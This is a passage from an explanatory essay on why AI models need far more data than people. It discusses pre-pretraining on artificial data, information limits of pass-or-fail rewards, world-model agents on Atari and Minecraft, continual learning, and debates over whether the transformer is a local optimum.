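After 164 million of these tokens, the researchers trained the network on text as usual. They kept its weights, except for the embeddings and the output layer, which had to change for the new vocabulary. In the main comparisons, with models of 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, the artificial stage lowered perplexity on web text, mathematics and code by 4 to 6 percent. A 6 percent reduction in perplexity corresponds to a reduction of about 0.06 in loss. To reach its final perplexity, the baseline needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as these models did, counting the artificial ones.

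Most of the benefit came through the attention layers. The grids contained no knowledge about language, so this fits the idea that the network had learned how to find and use relevant information. Simpler patterns worked best before training on code, and more complex ones worked best before training on web text and mathematics.

The most surprising result was that 164 million artificial tokens prepared a model better than 1.6 billion tokens of good web text. That comparison may have been biased against the web text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* notes that earlier studies reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps track of recent updates, between the two stages. It found that this reset made the final loss worse when both stages used natural text.

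### The test with equal computation

The same researchers reproduced one of the experiments with cellular automata and got 5.4 percent lower perplexity. They then changed only the random starting values of the embeddings, making them about 50 times smaller. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0 percent, and the artificial stage no longer made a measurable difference. Much of the stage's apparent benefit may therefore have come from correcting poor starting values.

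They also tested whether pre-pretraining on artificial data was a good use of computation. Each run had a fixed compute budget, and they used either none of it or 1 to 10 percent for pre-pretraining. They tried cellular automata, sequences of nested brackets, and lists of names and values that the model had to look up later. None of these gave a lower loss on natural text than training on natural text alone. This also held for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. Across three budgets, no kind of artificial data made the loss fall significantly faster as computation grew.

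One of these tests limited natural text to 100 million tokens, but it is weak evidence about training with abundant computation. Its compute limit allowed only about three passes over the text, by the usual estimate of 6ND operations, and Muennighoff and colleagues had found that up to four passes are almost as good as new data. Artificial data would be more likely to help after dozens of passes, when repeating the text has stopped helping.

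The results were similar when the artificial stage was added to the full training on text, which took extra computation. The stage still helped at 50 and 100 million tokens of natural text, even with the best starting values, but the benefit had gone by 1 billion tokens. The datasets where it helped are about the size of a child's language experience, so a suitable starting bias could explain part of children's efficiency without explaining why models need trillions of tokens.

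Artificial data add some information from outside the dataset, but very little, because everything the network learns from the grids comes from a short program and random numbers. The program is similar to the genome, which, according to one proposal, is compact and gives infants useful biases without storing detailed knowledge.

Those biases may not last. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* found that models started getting worse at predicting the artificial sequences as soon as training on natural text began. This does not prove that the models lost the general skills they had learned from the sequences, but the same thing happened when the first stage used computer code, which shares many words with ordinary text. When artificial data or code instead made up 5 percent of every batch throughout training, the models kept improving on it. Their loss on natural text was slightly lower than with a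 separate first stage, though the difference was significant for only some kinds of data.

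## Learning from experience with world models and replay

Even after pretraining on trillions of tokens, a model needs many expert examples to learn a new skill, and during reinforcement learning it then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. One reason is that the usual form of reinforcement learning uses only a pass-or-fail result from each attempt. Agents that also learn to predict the results of their actions have beaten human scores in some video games after two hours of play.

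### How little a pass-or-fail result tells a model

If a model passes a fraction p of its attempts at a task, the result of one attempt carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that this peaks at one bit, when the model passes half the time, and is 0.54 bits at one pass in eight. At one pass in a thousand it is 0.011 bits, so about 90 attempts supply a single bit. If the model always fails, the results carry no information at all.

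In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model gets per token from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. He estimates that each pretraining token supplies about three bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens supplies at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less. For a task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is 3 million.

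These ratios measure computation, since the model writes the tokens itself. For data efficiency, the information in each task matters more. A thousand attempts at one task provide at most 1,000 bits. An expert's 1,000-token solution would provide about 3,000 bits at Ord's rate for pretraining, and it helps even when the model cannot yet solve the task. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already has some chance of succeeding, which Patel says is why developers also have to buy expert examples.

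However, the number of bits is a poor guide to how useful they are. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a few hundred to a few thousand reinforcement learning updates often take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance, and that ten updates can be enough for a strong gain. The paper explains that most of the information in text concerns details of wording, while the reward concerns only success. As evidence, it notes that training a model to predict every token of its own successful attempts supplies far more bits but works less well.

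In the same essay, Ord accepts that this works only when a strong pretrained model is already close to the solution. Nobody could teach a network English from pass-or-fail results. He suspects that the gains are also narrow because such results carry so little information. DeepMind's early Atari agents became superhuman at single games, but learning one game usually made it harder to learn another.

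### How an agent learns with a world model

An attempt at a task provides much more information than its result alone. A player who loses a life in a video game has also seen how the enemies move and how far the character can jump. A world model learns from this information by predicting what happens after each action, so every moment of play becomes a training example, much as every token does in pretraining.

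Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, built an agent from four neural networks:

$$s_t=\mathcal{H}(o_t),\qquad(\hat{s}_{t+1},\hat{r}_t)=\mathcal{G}(s_t,a_t),\qquad p_t=\mathcal{P}(s_t),\qquad v_t=\mathcal{V}(s_t)$$

H compresses the screen image o into a short list of numbers, the state s. G is the world model itself, which predicts the next state and the reward r if the agent takes action a. P suggests promising actions, and V estimates the total future reward from a state. Learning repeats four steps:

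1. The agent plays and stores every image, action and reward in a memory.
2. Training adjusts H and G until the predicted rewards match the real ones and the predicted states match those computed from the real next images.
3. A search tries out several actions inside the world model and estimates where each would lead.
4. Training makes P favour the action that the search preferred and makes V match the search's estimate.

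The search values an imagined sequence of h actions at

$$\hat{r}_0+\gamma\hat{r}_1+\dots+\gamma^{h-1}\hat{r}_{h-1}+\gamma^{h}v(\hat{s}_h)$$

where γ is slightly below one and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can grab a coin or climb a ladder. The coin gives a reward of 1 now and leads to a state worth 2, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The ladder gives nothing now but leads to a state worth 5, for a total of 4.5. The agent can learn to prefer the ladder without trying either action in the real game.

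Replay, or training again on stored experience, lets an agent learn more from each hour of play. But old experience can mislead, because the rewards that followed a stored moment depended on how well the agent played at the time. EfficientZero V2 therefore reruns its search from the stored moment with its current networks. Early in training, when the world model is still unreliable, it relies on the recorded rewards instead.

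### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k is a standard test of data efficiency. It allows an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. The normalized score is

$$\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{score of random play}}{\text{human score}-\text{score of random play}}$$

so 1 is human level. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 for EfficientZero V2, and describe this as superhuman. Game by game, though, it beat the human score in only 15 of the 26. Here are some of the results:

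| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |

A few huge scores in fast games with frequent rewards raise the mean. The agent does worst where rewards are rare or where it has to explore a large area before finding any. In Private Eye it learned almost nothing. People start with the kind of prior knowledge that helped the players in Dubey and colleagues' study so much.

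Results from other agents show that a world model is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for this kind of efficiency. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, also planned with a learned model but had a mean score of only 0.56. The original EfficientZero, which added training to predict the next state, reached 1.95. BBF has no world model, but it uses a larger network and trains more often on each stored experience. It reached 2.25, although it beat the human score in only 12 games. Much of the saving in data may therefore come from reusing experience intensively, with or without a world model.

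The advantage also shrinks with more data. When Wang and colleagues allowed more play, the gap between EfficientZero V2 and other methods narrowed.

### Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft is a harder test because its worlds are vast and different every time. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first agent to find diamonds from scratch without human examples. It learned mainly by predicting its observations. In every training run, it found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps a second.

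Its successor, Dreamer 4, did not interact with the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it in three phases, using 2,541 hours of recorded human play that included the players' mouse and keyboard actions.

In the first stage, a network learned to compress video frames, and a world model learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. In the second stage, the researchers trained the world model further to predict both what the human players did when pursuing a given task and when they succeeded. This gave the agent a starting policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a way to judge success.

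In the third phase the agent practised inside the world model. Each practice run started from a moment in the recordings. The policy chose an action, the world model generated what the player would see next, and these two steps repeated. Training then made actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less. A penalty kept the policy close to human play, where the world model's predictions are most reliable.

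Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them, an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and obtained diamonds in 0.7 percent. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model of images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent after learning to copy the same players. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent rarely got beyond making sticks, although it had learned from 270,000 hours of online video, about 100 times as much data as Hafner's agent used.

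The 2,541 hours amount to about five months of a person's waking life, which is not an absurd amount for a learner with no other experience of the world. But the researchers also gave the agent help that a new player lacks, by labelling successful moments in the recordings and guiding it through a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks.

Most of the data did not need action labels. With labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model matched the fully labelled version on one measure of video accuracy and achieved 85 percent of that version's improvement on another. It could also apply what it had learned about actions to two regions of the game it had seen only in unlabelled video. If this carries over to ordinary video, an agent could learn most of what it needs to know about physics by watching, and need little data about its own body.

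Dreamer 4's world model is itself a transformer, with some attention layers that connect parts of the same frame and others that connect moments in time. Its data savings therefore come from what the network predicts and how the agent uses those predictions. But the model's memory spans only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Post-training for language models usually doesn't use a separate world model of this kind. In mathematics and programming, running a real checker often takes less compute and is more accurate than predicting its result. Learned world models are more useful where real attempts are slow or dangerous, as in driving. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving systems inside such models, but they still use far more driving data than a teenager learning to drive does.

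### Whether imagined practice counts as data

Byrnes argues that imagined practice should count as experience. In his reply to the LessWrong essay about brain size, he gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing about 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest, Byrnes says he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns.

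By that standard, EfficientZero V2 is less efficient than it looks. In robot-control tasks, its search simulates 32 states for each decision, so 100,000 decisions involve about 3.2 million simulated states, not counting the searches it repeats on old data. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to repeated passes over text. He accepts that both techniques are useful when data is scarce and computation is plentiful, but thinks we can learn little from them about how machines compare with people.

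People rehearse too, but someone replaying a conversation in their head is usually not taking in much else, so Byrnes concludes that rehearsal mostly replaces real experience instead of adding to it. Sleep could be an exception. But to make up a thousandfold difference with eight hours of sleep for every 16 hours awake, the brain would have to replay experience at about 2,000 times normal speed. Another commenter suggested that unconscious simulation might be that fast, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

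Which count to use depends on the purpose. A company whose robots break when they fall cares about the number of real attempts. Byrnes's count is fairer for judging whether a machine's learning algorithm is as good as the brain's, unless the brain does far more hidden practice than he believes.

### Writing experience into the weights

A language model's parameters, or weights, usually stay fixed after its release, so it loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. Continual learning would let a model keep what it learns from each day's work.

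The obvious way to learn from new experience is to keep training on it, but this often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old. Suppose a tiny network has two weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With both weights at 1, it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). It then learns that the answer for (1, 0) is 3, and training raises w₁ to 3. Its output for (1, 1) is now 4 instead of 2. Replaying the old example alongside the new one would have led training to w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which gets both right.

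To avoid forgetting, a large model would need to replay a well-chosen sample of everything it knows. Small updates cause less forgetting, but the model also learns less from them. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that a day of use yields very little useful training data, so continual learning runs into the same data inefficiency as other training. It also argues that notes and a long context can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this for short tasks, since models did much better when they could keep their earlier reasoning.

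Test-time training does change the weights during use. In a version that Tandon and colleagues published in 2025, a transformer reads a long text in pieces and updates some of its weights after each piece by next-token prediction. Pretraining prepares it for this by looking for starting weights θ that work well after an update:

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{read}}(\theta),\qquad\min_{\theta}L_{\text{later}}(\theta')$$

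L_read is the loss on the text the model has just read, L_later is the loss on what follows, and η sets the size of the update. With 3 billion parameters, the model benefited from longer texts about as much as a transformer with full attention did, but it was much worse at finding one specific detail. Because it discards the updates at the end of each text, it doesn't build a long-term memory and so avoids the problem of long-term forgetting.

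Nested learning, which Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed the same year, targets forgetting more directly. Different parts of the network update at different rates, so that the fast parts absorb recent input while the slow parts preserve older knowledge. The published language models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so they do not show whether a frontier model could learn a profession this way over months of work.

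In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes doubts that language models can pick up continual learning by imitating people. He argues that the process is far outside anything such a model can infer from its context, however long. If a system did keep learning by updating its weights, he would attribute the learning to the program that collects the data and runs the updates, so test-time training doesn't contradict his claim. He leaves open whether such a system could work.

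### What the brain might do differently

Byrnes thinks people learn efficiently because the brain runs a kind of model-based learning that nobody has discovered yet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as roughly one learning algorithm that starts from random connections, with a similar circuit repeated about 100 million times. The same design learns to see, speak and do science, and it can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, whereas Patel notes that millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work.

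Byrnes also expects this algorithm to need little hardware. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a gaming computer's graphics chip. He guesses that one such chip could even train a system with human-level abilities from scratch. But learning a small amount of information can still take a lot of computation. And although the cortex shows that a better learner is possible, nobody knows how it works, so it's unclear which of its features matter.

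Marblestone puts more weight on what the brain evolved to care about. In his conversation with Patel, he drew on Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into a learning part and a "Steering Subsystem" of inborn reactions and rewards. For example, a baby might flinch from birth at small dark things that move quickly towards it. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from everything the person knows. That part can then react to the word "spider", although a reaction to the word itself could not have evolved. A crude inborn reaction can thus label many learned concepts without the person needing a bad experience with each one.

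He also finds it strange that language models learn without a value function, an estimate of future reward like V in EfficientZero V2. A value function can give feedback before an attempt ends. If a player's expected chance of winning rises from 20 to 70 percent after one move, that move gets credit immediately. Dopamine seems to signal such changes. The cortex may add a world model that can predict any part of its input from any other part, including which plans lead to reward.

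Results on Atari games offer some support for better reward functions. DeepMind's Agent57, which got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score in all 57 games of a larger test, including those with very rare rewards, but it needed billions of frames. Marblestone himself says he doesn't know how the brain does it, and that language models have shown a system can learn language without human social instincts. Byrnes, who supplied much of the theory, still thinks the learning algorithm explains more of people's efficiency than the rewards do.

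The LessWrong essay argues that no major discovery is needed. It says that world models, replay, better rewards, generated data and continual learning could together close most of the gap that remains after allowing for people's prior knowledge and larger brains. Most of these would require more computation for each real experience. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 support the essay's argument in narrow settings, but combining the components with a language model has proved difficult. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that value functions and replay have both done worse than the simple method when researchers tried them with language models. It suggests that pretraining tunes a model so finely that learning from slightly outdated attempts disrupts the tuning.

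The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the discussion under the essay, its author agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for world models that keep learning and carry over to new settings. The author gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, if it had over 1,000 times the memory of a current Tesla computer. Byrnes thinks neither size nor cost is the real obstacle. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 cannot settle the disagreement, because each agent learned a single game or task from scratch. A better test would be to train one agent on many kinds of experience and measure how much practice it needs in an environment it has never seen.

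## Whether the transformer is a local optimum

If a much better way of learning exists, as Byrnes believes, it is puzzling that so many well-funded researchers have not found it. One possible explanation is that the transformer is a local optimum. The argument has three premises:

1. Designs close to the transformer do no better than it does, or only a little better.
2. Comparisons with other designs favour the transformer, because researchers have spent years fitting chips, software and training settings to it.
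3. A sufficiently different design could learn from far less data.

The first premise is false if taken strictly, because Merrill and colleagues' hybrid of attention and recurrence closely resembles the transformer and needed only half to two thirds as much data. A looser version is more plausible, since no similar design has come close to reducing the data needed a thousandfold.

The second premise also weakens the first. If comparisons are unfair to rivals, a nearby rival may already be better, unnoticed. The transformer would then not be a local optimum, and the field would be keeping it out of habit. Fairer tests of known designs could fix that, whereas escaping a real local optimum takes a new idea.

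The main evidence for the third premise is the brain, which shows that a learner can acquire language from far fewer words than a transformer does. It doesn't show that the brain's architecture is the reason, or that a similar design would run well on a computer.

### Why this is not a ceiling on deep learning

If the transformer is a local optimum, a different deep network might still learn as efficiently as a person. A permanent ceiling would mean that no deep network trained by gradient descent could ever do so, which is a much stronger claim.

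*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, and the transformer from 2017. A successor to the transformer could branch off at any of these points. One that branched off just before the transformer could still use gradient descent and most of today's chips.

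Models may also keep improving even if the transformer is a local optimum. Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau, but in June 2026 he wrote that he regretted using that word. He now compares them to chess engines. Each new version of Stockfish easily beats the last, but no version will ever do anything except play chess. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter.

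### Chips and software built for attention

In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Hardware once held back neural networks, whose main training method was well known by the 1980s but ran slowly on ordinary processors. In one of Hooker's examples, a 2012 Google network used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

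Transformers have benefited from their fit with the hardware. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence partly so that the hardware could process all positions at once. Nvidia later built a component called the Transformer Engine into its H100 chip. FlashAttention, a 2022 rewrite of the attention calculation, gives the same result as ordinary attention but runs much faster because it moves less data in and out of the chip's main memory. A new architecture starts without hardware or software tailored to it.

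Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, is looking for a new architecture at Core Automation, which he co-founded. In 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with the founders, he says that a theoretically better architecture has no practical value if it runs inefficiently on real hardware. This rule is sensible for a company, but if everyone follows it, the field will drop some designs for reasons unrelated to how much data they need.

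Even so, the hardware lottery explains less about data efficiency than about speed. A design that needs very little data can prove itself on a small dataset, where slow training is affordable. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, one pass over 100 million tokens takes about

$$6\times1.4\times10^{9}\times10^{8}=8.4\times10^{17}\text{ operations,}$$

or 35 minutes on one H100 that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If an architecture used the chip 100 times less efficiently, one pass would take 58 hours, and ten passes would take about three days on a machine with eight chips. Many university groups could afford that. Hardware would therefore hide a data-efficient design only if the design were slower still, or if its advantage appeared only on much larger datasets.

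Researchers can also adapt a losing idea to the hardware. The xLSTM, for example, changes recurrence so that training can process all positions in parallel.

### Years of tuning

A measured difference between two architectures depends partly on how well researchers have tuned each one. Let L* be the loss a design would reach with ideal settings, and s the extra loss caused by the settings actually used. Then

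$$L_{\text{rival}}-L_{\text{transformer}}=\left(L^{*}_{\text{rival}}-L^{*}_{\text{transformer}}\right)+\left(s_{\text{rival}}-s_{\text{transformer}}\right)$$

Only the first bracket is about the architecture, and the second can be larger. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on 200 million tokens, better settings lowered the loss of a single transformer from 3.75 to about 3.47. Merrill and colleagues' fit, extrapolated down to that amount of data, gives their hybrid an advantage of only about 0.17. A better architecture could therefore easily do worse than the transformer if it were poorly tuned.

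When transformers began to beat convolutional networks at image recognition around 2021, many researchers credited attention. In 2022 Liu and colleagues at Facebook retrained a standard convolutional network from 2015 with the newer training recipe, which raised its accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 percent. They then copied several details of the transformer's design, but not attention, and reached 82.0 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for a comparable transformer.

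Poor tuning of the baseline can also make a new design look better than it is. In 2017 Melis and colleagues at DeepMind found that a properly tuned ordinary LSTM beat several newer architectures that had seemed to surpass it.

Tests on small models can also mislead by understating an advantage that grows with scale. Gundlach writes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the gains from new algorithms have grown as models use more computation. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller in the smallest models he and his colleagues tested. A current rival to the transformer could likewise look weaker in small tests than it would at larger scale, and Merrill and colleagues' uncertain projections suggest this for a purely recurrent network.

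AI agents may soon make it easier to give many neglected architectures the kind of tuning that only the transformer has received. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 runs in which agents built on 18 different models tried to improve a training program's optimizer. The best agent closed 81.7 percent of the gap to the human record. But improving an existing optimizer is much easier than inventing a new design, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents could find an architecture very different from the transformer.

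### Why labs might avoid the risk

Alexander argues that new paradigms have been useful in the past because they let scaling continue after an older method stopped benefiting from it. Language models still improve with scale, so he expects the leading labs not to risk a replacement yet. According to The Next Web, LeCun similarly says that Silicon Valley is stuck in a trench, with everyone working on the same recipe and afraid of falling behind if they leave it.

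Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, makes a related complaint in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026). He has warned since 2023 that every company uses very similar techniques and data. His concern there is profit, because companies that all do the same thing can't keep a lead over one another. If he is right, the industry is also testing few alternatives.

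Each lab may be acting reasonably. Suppose ten labs could each bet a large training budget on a different new architecture, and each bet had a one in ten chance of working. The chance that at least one worked would be

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx65\text{ percent.}$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how a gamble can be good for the field and bad for any lab that takes it. The lab would lose its budget nine times out of ten, and if it succeeded, competitors could soon copy the result.

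The main objection is that labs do change their architectures. Many now use mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward step with many smaller ones and send every token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Models that combine attention with recurrence have also become more common.

This shows that labs will adopt a new design if it does well in moderate-sized tests. But both changes keep the attention mechanism, and developers value them mainly for saving computation or memory. They don't show how labs would treat a design that had little in common with the transformer.

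Another objection is that researchers have tested many proposed improvements and found that they didn't help. In 2021 Narang and colleagues at Google reimplemented many published changes to the transformer in a single program, and most made no meaningful difference. The simplest explanation is that most of the ideas were not very good. However, the changes that did help were mostly either minor or originally developed in that program, which suggests that test results depend a lot on implementation details. The study also covered only changes to the transformer, so it provides little evidence about more distant designs.

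### A long run of small gains, then a jump

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how small improvements can add up to a very large one. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. The best time fell from 45 minutes at the start in 2024 to about three minutes by January 2025. It stayed there until July and then fell again, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

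Herman Brunborg, who set the record in October 2026, lists all the records since January 2025 in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026). The first 74 improvements on his list were all fairly small, with a median of about 1 percent. Two of them came just from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the contestants use.

| Change | Record before | Record after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
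| 74 improvements, none above 8.1 percent | 214.2 seconds | 67.6 seconds | 68 percent |
| Several changes at once, including a large table of short token sequences | 67.6 seconds | 39.9 seconds | 41 percent |
| Hints from a lookup table | 39.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 83 percent |

Brunborg noticed that the machine's ordinary processors were mostly idle during training. He used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence of tokens in the training text. When the current text matches an entry, the table supplies the most likely continuations as hints, and training adjusts how strongly the network relies on them.

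The hints help most with passages that appear only a few times in the training text, such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*. On passages like this, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record-setting model had a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. A loss of 4 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 2 percent, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90 percent. Most of the overall gain, though, came from more ordinary repeated text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

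A long run of small gains is therefore weak evidence that no large gain remains. But the speedrun is only a loose analogy for a local optimum. Small changes were still helping right up to the jump, so the earlier programs were not at an optimum. The idea behind the jump was also close to an earlier one, because one of the 74 small improvements had already added a table for pairs of tokens. The jump did not require replacing the transformer, because the lookup table was an addition to the network.

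The record also measures time rather than data. According to the contest's code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*, a record of 2 minutes 20 seconds needed 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for the original 45-minute version. So the earlier records had cut the data needed about 14-fold as a side effect. Brunborg's hint table draws on 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the 2-minute-20-second record used for training.

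METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also cautions that the list of records leaves out ideas that failed, and that what helps a model with 124 million parameters may not matter for one with hundreds of billions. Q Labs set up Slowrun as a contrast to such contests, because different methods look promising when speed doesn't matter. If commercial developers care more about the cost of computation than about the amount of data, they may also have passed over designs that learn slowly but need little text.

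### Which part the critics blame

Few of the best-known critics of language models blame attention itself. LeCun, for example, blames language modelling. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports his October 2026 talk in Seoul, where he said the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. He accepts that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but says most of the real world is much less predictable.

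His example is a camera panning across a room. A network can't know what will come into view, so if it has to predict every pixel, it produces a blurry average of the possibilities. His alternative, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), predicts a summary of the scene instead. In simplified form, training minimizes

$$\left\|P\big(E(x)\big)-E(y)\right\|^{2}$$

where x is the part of a video that the network has seen, y is a part it has not, E turns each into a list of numbers, and P predicts the second list from the first. E can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the path of every droplet in a splash. Training needs safeguards, because otherwise E could give every video the same summary, which would make prediction perfect and useless.

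JEPA changes the objective and the data, but it can still use a transformer. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun worked there, is built from transformer layers. It trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple movements of a robot arm. If LeCun is right, transformers could still be used after language modelling is abandoned.

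Marcus goes further and doubts that deep learning is enough on its own. Alexander describes him as expecting deep learning to be combined with something else. Marcus has long argued that this should include symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and programs.

Case and Danger tested how far symbolic methods can get without a neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33 percent on the public puzzles, using only 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with a neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

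Those scores are low by current standards, since the neural model Inkling 2 Small has scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. If the transformer is a local optimum, an early version of a very different design should score badly, but so would a design that will never become competitive. The program also relies on more than the examples, because its creators gave it pattern-matchers based on the kind of core knowledge that infants may be born with.

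Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks a fundamental problem is that models generalize much worse than people. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarizes what he told Patel in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the field was returning to research. He thought more data, parameters and computation would still help but were unlikely to bring another leap like those of the past decade. He did not say whether the architecture, the objective or the training algorithm causes the poor generalization, and any of them could be responsible.

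Byrnes blames the learning algorithm. His preferred alternative, reinforcement learning with a world model, could still use neural networks.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is closer to the defenders of scaling. In December 2025 he said that developers should push scaling as far as possible because it would be at least a key part of human-level AI, though he guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more confident in existing methods. He told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning. On that view, much of the data gap comes from unfairly comparing pretraining with human learning alone. Amodei's argument doesn't address Patel's point that a model needs expert examples for each new skill after pretraining.

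Predictions from both sides have failed. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis argued that no known method would lead to human-level AI, and that the language model's eventual successor might be anything from a slight change to its architecture to a completely new approach. He also expected GPT-6 to bring only subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps". GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar games is hard to reconcile with that prediction. On the other side, Jerry Tworek, Anil's co-founder at Core Automation, believed in 2024 that large-scale reinforcement learning might produce human-level AI in 2025, but he has since changed his mind.

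### Companies looking for a successor

Investors have put billions of dollars into alternatives, so a shortage of money alone does not explain why the transformer has no successor. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun says its video models can already detect physically impossible events on screen. Tech Times also reports that May 2026 preprints from his circle supported JEPA's training target but found current models still brittle.

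Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has raised $7 billion. By August 2026 the company had published no research, though investors expected a first model soon. Outsiders could only guess at its methods from Sutskever's interviews.

Core Automation wants a model that keeps learning after its release. Tworek says neither a longer context nor further training is enough. He wants to build the learning procedure into the architecture, so that the model can learn from a few examples without forgetting.

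Neither founder thinks this requires abandoning the transformer. But Anil sees its fixed depth as a bottleneck, and regards chain of thought as a patch that adds computation but requires the model to write out one token after another. Combining fast learning with stable memory is still a design goal, one that earlier research on continual learning has struggled to achieve.

Oak Lab similarly aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded it with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports Sutton's view that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backpropagation algorithm.

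The published evidence for continual backpropagation mainly concerns a different problem. In 2024 Sutton and his colleagues showed that networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. The algorithm prevents this by resetting a few little-used parts of the network at a time. That would be useful for an agent that never stops learning, but the result doesn't show that the agent would remember old tasks or need fewer examples.

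Sutton and Javed also call training on generated data "a big mistake", because they think the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture. Yet generated text helped in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which aimed to learn more from a fixed collection of documents.

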